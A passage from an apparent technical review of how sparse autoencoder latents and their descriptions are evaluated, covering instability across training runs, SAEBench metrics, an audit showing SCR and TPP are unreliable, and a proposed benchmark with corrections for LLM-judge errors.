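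Some latents that did not reappear still had good descriptions. One was described as "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and this description scored 0.87 on detection. The latent's partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples for their high scores, and latents found in more of the SAEs had better descriptions on average. But a researcher who trained only the other SAE would probably not have learned that the model's activations distinguish these abbreviations.

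Low overlap can also exaggerate how much two SAEs disagree. Suppose one SAE has latents along the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine between a latent from one SAE and a latent from the other is 0.67, so the SAEs share no latents by the 0.7 standard, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

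*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that something like this happens in real SAEs. Individual unstable latents did not reappear in retrained SAEs, but the low-dimensional subspaces they lay in did. Reconstructing activations and preserving predictions depended mostly on the stable latents. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. An evaluator should therefore expect the effect claim to fail more often for unstable latents, even when their descriptions fit the text that activates them.

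Training on different amounts of data gives a similar result. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on between 5 million and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and probing scores were often close to the full-data scores with as few as 5 million tokens, and auto-interp scores sometimes fell as the data increased. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of latents matched the full-data SAE by the same 0.7 standard at 5 million tokens, rising to 29 per cent at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28 to 47 per cent.

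Many more latents match under a looser standard, which requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree on a partner but sets no minimum cosine similarity. At 5 million tokens, 67 per cent of the BatchTopK latents met this standard. Partners matched this way may still differ in meaning. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent's description concerned medical topics, and the other's concerned mathematical expressions and code.

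Even the stricter figures may overestimate how much independent runs agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from one random seed.

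### Is there one correct dictionary?

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is complete, unique and atomic, where atomic means that the units do not break down into smaller ones. The paper tests completeness and atomicity.

To test for completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. A latent that improved reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that worsened it duplicated something already there. On GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure". An SAE with 768 latents had nothing similar and reconstructed activations much less accurately on text where that latent was active. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, as was each larger SAE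 they tested, up to 6,144 latents.

A second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first to test whether they were atomic, expressed each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with "E", among others. The sparsity penalty encourages such combined latents because they reduce the number active at once. For example, an SAE could represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, and a blue square would activate two of them. If it instead had nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, a blue square would activate only one.

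These decompositions are approximate. The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so part of the "Einstein" direction may be specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that users should choose a size to suit the task.

Peng and colleagues, whose theory assumes that true features exist, are more hopeful. They predict that general latents that split as a dictionary grows will return once it is large enough to hold both the general and the specific ones. They tested this in embedding models on word prefixes, places and biological species. The two largest dictionaries, with about 65,000 and 131,000 latents, were best at recovering features at every level of generality.

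Peng and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the directions in a small SAE persist in larger ones, while Paulo and Belrose found that 30 per cent were shared between runs. Both results may be right, because SAEs could agree on a core of common features and disagree on most of the rest. Peng and colleagues started from a small dictionary of 4,096 latents, which on their theory would contain mainly the most common features. Paulo and Belrose counted every latent in a much larger dictionary, including the rare ones. The studies also used different kinds of model, so this explanation is still a guess.

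### What instability refutes

Precision, sensitivity and effect apply to one latent in one trained SAE, so retraining cannot make that latent's description false. If a latent is active on percentage signs and almost nothing else, "percentage signs" describes it correctly even if a second training run produces no similar latent.

Instability does refute the claim that an SAE has found the one true list of the model's features. Some researchers hoped to use such a list to show that a model lacks some property, such as a tendency to lie. But if one SAE has no latent for deception, another trained on the same activations might have one, so failing to find it in a single SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks that tendency.

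Instability also weakens claims about the model itself, because "the model has a feature for legal citations" implies that other reasonable methods should find that feature too. An evaluator can test such a claim by taking the description written for a latent in one SAE and finding the latent it fits best in each of several others, trained from different starting weights. If the description's precision and sensitivity remain high, the other SAEs also separate legal citations from other text, even if the directions differ. If they fall, a group of latents may still separate them together, so the evaluator should test groups before concluding that the other SAEs lack the distinction.

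## Checking that the metrics can be trusted

Comparing an SAE with its controls, or with another SAE, requires a metric that can distinguish them. Some metrics give a different score on each run with the same SAE, and others are repeatable but don't measure quality. Researchers have begun to test for both faults, mostly in the metrics of SAEBench, the standard benchmark for SAEs.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because researchers usually judged new designs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, without knowing whether this made them more useful. It has eight metrics:

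- *Loss recovered* measures how much of the language model's ability to predict text remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
- *Automated interpretability* is an auto-interp score from a detection test.
- *k-sparse probing* measures how accurately a classifier detects a labelled concept using only k latents.
- *RAVEL* averages the cause and isolation scores for changing one attribute of a city or a Nobel laureate.
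- *Feature absorption* measures how far other latents take over from the general latents for a word's first letter.
- *Unlearning* measures how far suppressing some latents lowers the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology, provided that its accuracy on other subjects barely changes.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) measures how much ablating a few latents reduces a classifier's reliance on a misleading attribute.
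- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) measures whether ablating the latents for one class harms the detection of that class more than the detection of others.

The roughly 200 SAEs tested came from seven designs, had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and were trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Reconstruction quality predicted the other scores poorly. BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best at an L0 below 100, but Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of sparsity. Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability scores but made absorption worse.

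Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics, including SCR and TPP, so part of the case for that design depends on whether these two metrics work. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining all eight metrics into a single score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

### How probing, SCR and TPP work

K-sparse probing requires texts labelled for a concept, such as whether they are in French. The evaluator averages each latent's activation over the tokens of a text, then chooses the k latents whose averages differ most between French texts and the rest. The evaluator then trains a linear probe on those k latents, and the score is the probe's accuracy on 1,000 new texts. Karvonen and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. A later version called sae-probes uses the 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and tunes the probe's settings for each task.

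SCR begins with a deliberately biased classifier. In one case, the training texts are biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so the classifier can rely on gender to identify the profession. The evaluator finds the N latents that contribute most to a separate probe for gender and ablates them. The evaluator then tests the classifier on a balanced set, which also includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

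SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

where A_biased and A_ablated are the classifier's accuracy on profession before and after the ablation, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If these are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the ablation has closed half the gap and the score is 0.5.

TPP uses several classes, such as five professions, with a separate probe for each. To target dentists, the evaluator ablates the N latents that contribute most to the dentist probe and measures how much accuracy every probe loses. The score is the targeted probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes, averaged over all choices of target. If the dentist probe falls from 0.95 to 0.75 and the others fall from 0.95 to 0.93, dentists contribute 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 to that average.

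SCR and TPP both give higher scores to an SAE that keeps each concept in a few latents of its own. Both also require the evaluator to fix N, the number of latents to ablate, in advance, and the right number may differ between SAEs. If one latent holds all the information about gender, setting N to 10 also ablates nine others.

Karvonen and colleagues preserve the reconstruction error in SCR and TPP but not in RAVEL, where preserving it often lowered the score by about 0.02. RAVEL scores therefore include the effect of imperfect reconstruction.

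### Data with known answers

Testing whether a metric measures quality requires SAEs whose quality is already known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial data for this purpose. Its standard dataset has 16,384 true features, each a random direction in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 features are active at a time. An activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by a random strength, plus a constant offset.

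The features depend on one another, unlike those in most earlier artificial data. The researchers arranged 10,880 of them in 128 trees, where each feature has up to four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and only one child of a parent can be active at a time. For example, "dog" and "bird" both imply "animal" but exclude each other. To add weaker correlations, the researchers drew a random number for every feature from a correlated normal distribution and made a feature active if its number exceeded a threshold, which was higher for rarer features. The most common features are active on up to 40 per cent of samples and the rarest on about 0.05 per cent.

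They score an SAE on this data in two ways. *Dictionary match* compares directions by pairing latents with true features one to one, so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, and averaging the similarity of the pairs. *Firing accuracy* compares each latent's activations with those of the true feature closest to its decoder direction, using an F1 score calculated from the latent's precision and sensitivity in detecting that feature.

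An SAE can recover the directions of true features well and still have poor firing accuracy, meaning that its latents are active on the wrong samples. Suppose a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that of a true feature, which is active on 100 samples. The latent is active on 95 of these, but its threshold is too low, so it is also active on 285 other samples. Its precision is 0.25, its sensitivity is 0.95 and its F1 score is 0.40. Firing accuracy is closer to semantic faithfulness than direction recovery is, because describing this latent as the true feature would be wrong for three quarters of the samples on which it is active.

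Of the five designs, Matryoshka SAEs had the best firing accuracy, at about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The five did not include plain TopK, which did best when Korznikov and colleagues used the same benchmark. The matching pursuit SAE, also one of the five, explained the most variance but did poorly on both match and accuracy. It chooses its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while the other two scores fell, so it was using accidental overlaps between features to reconstruct the activations.

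Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the data a best case, because every feature is a direction, as SAEs assume. The data may be harder than data from a real model in other respects. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. The researchers also estimate that the features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Nobody knows how many features such a model has, or how strongly they depend on one another.

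Board games fall between artificial data and ordinary language. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied language models trained only on lists of moves from chess or Othello. A program can compute the correct position of the pieces from the moves, and linear probes can recover the position from the models' activations. For chess, the researchers listed 768 properties, one for each kind of piece on each square. *Coverage* is the F1 score of the best latent for each property, averaged over all properties. *Board reconstruction* finds latents that indicate a property with at least 95 per cent precision in 1,000 games, then tests whether they can be used to rebuild the board in 1,000 others.

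The researchers chose the properties, so an SAE that represents the board in a different but equally valid way would score badly. But the board has an advantage over artificial data for testing descriptions, because a computer can check a plain-language description such as "a knight on f3" in any position.

SynthSAEBench has no text, and its features have no meanings to describe. Researchers can use it to test metrics that compare latents with labels, but not metrics in which a judge reads a description. They also can't use it to test RAVEL, which requires a language model to produce answers. The metrics it can't test are the ones most directly concerned with semantic faithfulness.

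### Repeating a test on the same autoencoder

In May 2026, Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, published an audit of its probing, SCR, TPP, auto-interp and RAVEL tests, together with sae-probes. He set five requirements for a good metric:

1. It rises with an SAE's true quality, where this is known.
2. It rises as an SAE trains.
3. It gives nearly the same score when someone repeats it with a different random seed.
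4. It separates different SAEs by much more than it fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next.
5. It ranks SAEs in the same order under settings that should be interchangeable.

He tested these by repeating each evaluation on one SAE, by following SAEs through training, and by scoring SAEs trained on artificial data.

For the first test, he ran every evaluation five times on a public SAE with about 65,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The spread of each evaluation's five scores shows how large a difference between two SAEs must be to be meaningful.

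Suppose two SAEs are equally good, and an evaluator scores each of them once. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2. If the evaluator knew σ, 95 per cent of such differences would lie within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ. But five runs provide only an estimate, s, and allowing for the error in it means replacing 1.96 with 2.776, the value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The minimum reliable difference is then

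2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, cause and isolation averaged | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| k-sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

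For auto-interp, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.004 = 0.016. Another SAE would be reliably better than this one if it scored 0.860, but not if it scored 0.850. For TPP with ten latents, the threshold of 0.039 is larger than the score, so a single run could not distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero.

The auto-interp figure comes from 1,000 latents per SAE. With only 200 latents, on a smaller SAE, Chanin found a standard deviation of about 0.01, which puts the threshold near 0.04. The 0.02 difference between a trained SAE and its soft-frozen control was also measured on 200 latents, so it is probably too small to count as a real difference.

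Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. If the evaluator scores each SAE S times, the multiplier becomes t × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This is about 2.27 for three runs and 1.46 for five. Chanin states 1.6 and 1.0, both lower than his own formula gives.

RAVEL's cause and isolation scores each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02 across runs, but their average was very stable because a run that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Evaluators who publish the two scores separately therefore need several runs to measure either one well.

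### Deliberately broken autoencoders

Chanin also scored two SAEs he had deliberately damaged. In the first, he shuffled the decoder directions, so each latent was active on the same texts as before but wrote a different latent's direction. The auto-interp score stayed at 0.790, and the scores for both kinds of probing did not change beyond the noise. TPP and SCR fell to about zero, and RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

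Auto-interp and probing use only the encoder, so an SAE can score well on both even if its latents' effects on the model are unrelated to their descriptions.

The second SAE had random weights and the same L0 as the original. It scored 0.74 on both kinds of probing and 0.69 on auto-interp. In SAEBench's auto-interp test, the judge sees 14 texts for each latent, ten chosen at random and four that activate it. A judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 0.71 on a rare latent, rather than 0.5.

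### Scores during training

Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at regular intervals during training. Probing, auto-interp and average RAVEL scores rose throughout. TPP and SCR scores fell in all four SAEs with 50 or more latents ablated. Even with ten ablated, SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

This appears to contradict *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), which introduced SCR and TPP and reported that SCR improved on average during training. But SAEs in that experiment reached 85 per cent of their SCR score within the first 20 million tokens, whereas Chanin measured the trend only after 100 million. Both results could be right if the score rises steeply at first and then slowly declines. SCR would then be useful for telling a barely trained SAE from a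 reasonable one, but misleading for comparing good ones.

Requiring scores to rise during training also assumes that training improves what the metric measures. SAEs might instead get worse at isolating concepts as they train, because the pressure for sparsity encourages absorption. A falling score is a reason to suspect the metric, but showing that the metric is at fault requires data with known answers.

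To test finer distinctions, Chanin trained a second set of SAEs. These were four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, with three random starts for each version. He then calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the version, the random start and fluctuation during training. For k-sparse probing with one latent, the version accounted for 5 per cent and the random start for 71 per cent, so a comparison based on one run of each version would mostly reflect differences between random starts.

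Only 7 of 34 metrics clearly distinguished the four versions from one another, meaning that the version accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variation. Noise alone would produce such a result less than once in 1,000 trials. Another 12, including auto-interp at 16 per cent, gave weak evidence of a difference. The count of 34 includes some tests more than once, at different settings. The four versions may also hardly differ in quality, in which case even a good metric would not separate them.

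Four of the seven successful metrics measure reconstruction or the share of latents in use. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's average. A metric that separates SAEs consistently is not necessarily valid. Explained variance is very consistent, yet it favours the matching pursuit SAE.

The metrics also gave different rankings of the same SAEs. The average rank correlation between metrics, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.44 across the four very different SAEs and 0.08 across the four similar ones. Among the similar SAEs, k-sparse probing with one latent tended to reverse the order given by the same test with ten.

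### Scores against known answers

For the last test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. He added a perfect SAE, whose latents had the exact directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features. He then built artificial versions of k-sparse probing, SCR and TPP, with questions such as whether feature 1,347 is active, and compared the scores with the SAEs' true quality.

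| Metric | Rank correlation with dictionary match | Rank correlation with firing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Probing for one feature, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| SCR, 10 latents | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

TPP scores with ten latents were unrelated to dictionary match, and SAEs with better firing accuracy tended to score lower. SCR with ten latents ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, though it otherwise looks acceptable. With 500 latents, better SAEs scored worse on SCR. Chanin does not explain this, but a plausible cause is that SCR ablates a fixed number of latents. A perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the misleading attribute, so the others ablated may carry useful information. At 500 latents, more than a tenth of the dictionary, they could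 easily include the latents for the attribute the classifier should use.

Probing did best, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while their dictionary match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either measure of quality. That is reasonable for comparing SAEs in general but too lenient for semantic faithfulness, which depends on when a latent is active. The probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so a latent isn't penalized for being weakly active on thousands of irrelevant texts.

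Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. He calls sae-probes the most reliable metric he tested and attributes its reliability to its many datasets and better probe training. However, he could check only a simpler, artificial version of probing against known answers, not sae-probes itself.

### Limits of the audit

The training experiments all used one layer of one language model. The four longest training runs had one random seed each, and the similar SAEs had three, the fewest that allow such an analysis. When Chanin varied the artificial data, SCR's correlation with dictionary match ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, but each figure comes from five trained SAEs and one seed. The case against TPP and SCR is still strong, because they failed in several independent ways. Karvonen and colleagues had already seen a warning sign when SAEs trained on a language model with random weights scored higher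 on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model, though they cautioned that the probes on the two models were not comparable.

For auto-interp, the audit shows that the score is repeatable and rises during training, but not that SAEs with higher scores have more accurate descriptions. The audit does not cover the absorption or unlearning metrics.

### Rules for a new benchmark

The audit suggests testing each metric on deliberately broken SAEs before using it on real ones. Scores on a metric for the effect claim should collapse when the decoder is shuffled, and scores on a metric for precision or sensitivity should collapse when the encoder is random. Where a perfect SAE can be built, it should score highest. The broken SAEs' scores should be reported beside the published results, because they show each metric's effective baseline.

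Evaluators should run each metric at least five times on the same SAE, publish the standard deviation and ignore differences below the threshold. Testing the same latents each time can reduce the noise. It halved the standard deviation of auto-interp on the SAE in the table, but made less difference on some other SAEs. Repeated evaluations of one SAE measure only the noise in the evaluation. A claim that one design is better than another also requires several training runs of each, since the random start often matters more than the design.

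Testing a metric on more concepts is more informative than repeating the test on the same ones. SCR and TPP each draw on two datasets, and rerunning them with new seeds cannot show whether those datasets are typical. If a metric has a setting, such as the number of latents to ablate, its designers should vary that setting and reject the metric if the ranking reverses.

Metrics that use descriptions need a different kind of known answer, because artificial activations have no text to describe. One way to supply it is to start with a description that a computer can verify, such as "Arabic script" or "a knight on f3", and write versions that are wrong by a known amount. For a latent that responds to Arabic script, "non-Latin script" is too broad, "Arabic script in news articles" is too narrow, and "Hebrew script" is false. A metric that gives all four descriptions of this latent similar scores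 cannot measure semantic faithfulness, even if its scores are repeatable.

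## Assembling the benchmark and reading its scores

The specification below combines the tests for the four claims into one benchmark. It is a new proposal that nobody has run yet. The pass marks are judgement calls, so an evaluator should publish the full range of scores as well as the pass rates.

| Claim | Test for each latent | Pass mark | Control that should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Take 100 texts that activate the latent, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and ask a judge whether the description applies | 0.8, after correcting for the judge's errors | Another latent's description |
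| Sensitivity | Have a language model write 100 texts that fit the description, and count how many activate the latent | 0.8 | Another latent's description |
| Distinctiveness | Compare the description's overlap with this latent and with the eight latents most often active on the same texts | Highest of the nine | A neighbour's description |
| Effect | Ablate the latent in 64 contexts, with the reconstruction error preserved, and measure the output that the description names | A larger change in the predicted direction than in 95 of 100 matched ablations | An SAE with a shuffled decoder |

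### Models, layers and autoencoders

To support a general claim about SAE designs, the benchmark should test them on at least two language models from different families, at an early, a middle and a late layer of each. Several layers are needed because both reconstruction error and the size of a latent's effect change greatly with depth. Comparing two designs, with three random starts per design at each layer, requires 36 SAEs.

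An evaluator who cannot train 36 SAEs should drop a model or some layers but keep the repeated training runs, because with only one run it is impossible to tell whether a result is due to the SAE's design or to chance. Results from a single layer are still informative about that layer.

The SAEs should have the same L0, dictionary size and training text. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that researchers should record how each design scales its decoder directions. Doubling the length of a direction halves the activation needed to produce the same output, so an activation threshold of 1 would correspond to outputs of different sizes in two SAEs that scale their directions differently. The benchmark avoids this problem by counting a latent as active whenever its activation is above zero.

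### Which latents to test

The choice of latents can change a score more than almost anything else. Meng and colleagues tested their description-writing model on two samples of latents from the same SAE. Its descriptions agreed with the reference descriptions for 80.5 per cent of 200 latents from the start of the dictionary, but for only 56.1 per cent of 1,000 latents from the whole dictionary. The SAE was a Matryoshka SAE, so training had required the first latents to work without the later ones.

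A uniform sample avoids that bias but contains few of the most active latents. Here is an invented SAE with 65,000 latents:

| Share of tokens on which a latent is active | Latents | Average number active per token | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.01% | 40,000 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 20,000 | 6.0 | 70% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 4,500 | 13.5 | 60% |
| Over 1% | 500 | 25.0 | 30% |

The 500 most frequent latents account for more than half of all activations, but a uniform sample of 1,000 latents would include only about eight of them. Sampling in proportion to frequency would instead underrepresent rare latents, with only about 26 of 1,000 draws coming from the rarest 40,000.

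The benchmark therefore draws the same number of latents from each frequency band and calculates two average pass rates: 63 per cent when the bands are weighted by their number of latents, and 45 per cent when they are weighted by their activations. Unlike a fixed list of latent indices, the bands can be reused for other SAEs. Chanin calls for reproducible selections of this kind to replace random sampling.

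Some latents will be active too rarely to test. Tian and colleagues excluded an average of 35 per cent of latents in SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and 79 per cent in SAEs with a million. If 90 per cent of the testable latents passed in both groups, the pass rate among all latents would be 59 per cent for the smaller SAEs and 19 per cent for the largest. The evaluator should publish the pass rate among testable latents and the pass rate among all latents.

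### How many latents

For a simple random sample of n latents with a pass rate of P, the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(P(1 − P)/n)

Near 50 per cent, this is 6.9 percentage points for 200 latents and 3.1 points for 1,000.

Comparing two SAEs takes more latents, because both pass rates are uncertain. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each SAE needs

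n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2P(1 − P)/d²

Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between pass rates near 50 per cent requires 7.84 × 0.5/0.0025, or about 1,570, latents per SAE. With 200 latents per SAE, the number *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used for auto-interp, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 14 points.

Sampling equally from each frequency band makes the unweighted average less precise, because the largest band supplies only a quarter of the sample. For the invented SAE, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 3,000 latents. These figures don't account for differences between training runs, which the evaluator has to estimate from the repeated random starts.

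### Writing the descriptions

The same language model should write every description, for both trained SAEs and controls, so that differences in scores cannot come from using different describers. Each description has two parts: what activates the latent, and what the latent makes more likely in the output. The two parts together are limited to about 30 words, which stops the describer from just listing its examples.

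Another way to control the wording is to describe latents in a structured language, as *Semantic Regexes* (2025) does. This should make it easier to see when two latents have the same description. But a benchmark that accepts only structured descriptions would no longer test the prose descriptions that most people read.

The evaluator should publish a dated copy of the descriptions before anyone draws the test text. Otherwise, the evaluator could easily revise a description after seeing where it fails, then report the revised version's score as the original's.

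### Choosing the test text

The describer and the tests must use different text. Puri and colleagues wrote their descriptions from the training portion of a large public dataset and tested them on its test portion. The benchmark should also include several kinds of text, such as web pages, code, scientific papers and a language other than English, with separate results for each. A description such as "quantities in recipes" might be accurate on web pages but fail on laboratory protocols.

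For each latent, the judge also reads 100 hard negatives, and the evaluator reports separately how many of them the description wrongly fits.

The benchmark keeps texts that only partly fit a description and calculates each score twice, counting them first as matches and then as non-matches. Puri and colleagues instead had a judge rate each text as a clear match, a partial match or no match, then discarded the partial matches before scoring, and *Semantic Regexes* does the same. When Puri and colleagues compared judges, their reference judge, GPT-4o, rated 19,716 texts as clear matches and 24,766 as partial ones. Discarding the partial matches would remove more than half of the texts that fit a description at all, and probably the hardest ones.

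### Correcting for the judge's errors

A cheaper judge can be noticeably worse. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o's ratings on 93 per cent of the non-matches, 79 per cent of the clear matches and 45 per cent of the partial matches. Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, agreed on only 21 per cent of the clear matches and gave a usable answer less than 9 per cent of the time. Two models can agree and both be wrong, so people need to label some of the texts.

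The labels give two error rates. The judge's own sensitivity, q₁, is the share of fitting texts that it accepts, which is a different quantity from the sensitivity of a latent. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of non-fitting texts that it rejects. If the description really applies to a share θ of the texts, the judge accepts a share

r = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

because it accepts some fitting texts correctly and some others by mistake. Solving for θ gives

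θ = (r + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and traces the formula to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. For a judge with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, the formula is θ = (r − 0.05)/0.85. It corrects an observed rate of 50 per cent to 52.9 per cent, and one of 20 per cent to 17.6 per cent. For this judge, the observed rate is too low when the true rate is above one third and too high when it is below.

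The human labels add uncertainty of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where n is the number of texts the judge rates, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled texts that do and do not fit. With 10,000 rated texts, 200 labelled texts of each kind and an observed rate of 50 per cent, the margin is about 3.3 points, nearly all of it from the human labels. Much of this cancels when the evaluator compares two SAEs, because the difference in true rates is then just the difference in observed rates divided by 0.85.

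The cancellation requires the judge to have the same error rates for both SAEs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of labels across models depends on this assumption, and warns that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small. For a judge with 60 per cent sensitivity and 55 per cent specificity, an error of 1 point in the observed rate becomes nearly 7 points after correction. The judge will probably make more mistakes on hard negatives than on ordinary text, because they are chosen to confuse, so they need their own human labels.

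The correction is not enough to measure a rare latent's sensitivity on ordinary text. Suppose a latent is active on 1 token in 1,000, its description applies to 95 per cent of those tokens, and the judge accepts 5.1 per cent of all other tokens. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers that 5.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent, which puts the latent's sensitivity at 44 per cent. But if the judge's 95 per cent specificity was estimated from 400 human labels, its margin of error is about 2 points, and the latent's sensitivity could be anywhere from 4 to 100 per cent. The benchmark therefore uses newly written texts to measure sensitivity. People should check a sample of those texts too, since a language model may write only the most typical examples of a concept.

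### Controls and publication

The evaluator runs every test on the controls as well as on the trained SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the SAE, and repeating the training where possible. The baselines need their own descriptions, because a random latent can have a true description.

Another control is to give each latent the description of a different latent from the same frequency band. This takes much less compute because it requires no training. If the scores hardly fall, the test is not measuring whether the description fits.

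To let others check the results, the evaluator should publish the sampled latents, the descriptions, the prompts, the exact version of each language model, every judgement, the human labels and the control scores. The individual judgements matter because nobody can repeat the original test once a company withdraws the model it used. Chanin found that the noise in a metric could be about twice as large for one SAE as for another, so the evaluator should also report each result with the standard deviation for that SAE.

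### An invented latent, tested on all four claims

Suppose an SAE has a latent described as "quantities in recipes; makes an ingredient more likely next". This example, including its numbers, is invented.

The judge accepts the description for 83 of the 100 texts that activate the latent. Correcting for the error rates above gives a precision of (0.83 − 0.05)/0.85, or 0.92.

*Sensitivity.* The latent activates on 46 of 100 new texts containing quantities in recipes. The evaluator reads the activations directly, so this figure needs no correction for judge error.

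*Distinctiveness.* The overlap between a latent and a description follows from the other two scores:

overlap = 1 / (1/precision + 1/sensitivity − 1)

For this latent, the overlap is 1/(1/0.92 + 1/0.46 − 1), or 0.44. The latent with the next-highest overlap is active on measurements of every kind. It is active on 95 per cent of the recipe quantities, but the description applies to only 25 per cent of the texts that activate it, so its overlap is 0.25.

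*Effect.* In 64 contexts where the latent is active, the model gives ingredient words a total probability of 31 per cent on average. Ablating the latent lowers this average by 0.4 percentage points. The evaluator then ablates 100 other latents of similar frequency and strength, and 38 of these ablations lower the average by more.

| Claim | Result | 95 per cent interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
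| Precision | 0.92 | 0.82 to 1 | Pass |
| Sensitivity | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 | Fail |
| Distinctiveness | 0.44, against 0.25 for the next latent | Not calculated | Pass |
| Effect | 0.4 points, exceeded by 38 of 100 controls | Not calculated | Fail |

The precision interval assumes 200 human-labelled texts of each kind. Given this profile, someone who sees that the latent is active can be fairly confident that the text contains a quantity in a recipe. They cannot treat an inactive latent as evidence that the text contains no such quantity, and they have no reason to expect that changing the latent will change the model's choice of ingredients.

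### A bad description or a bad latent

A low score may come from a poor description or from the latent itself, and the pattern of scores is only a first clue to which. Puri and colleagues examined a latent whose description captured its main concept but scored low on purity, and concluded that the latent was polysemantic. Their rules, however, allow a latent to respond to several unrelated topics as long as the description names them all, so a longer description might have raised the score.

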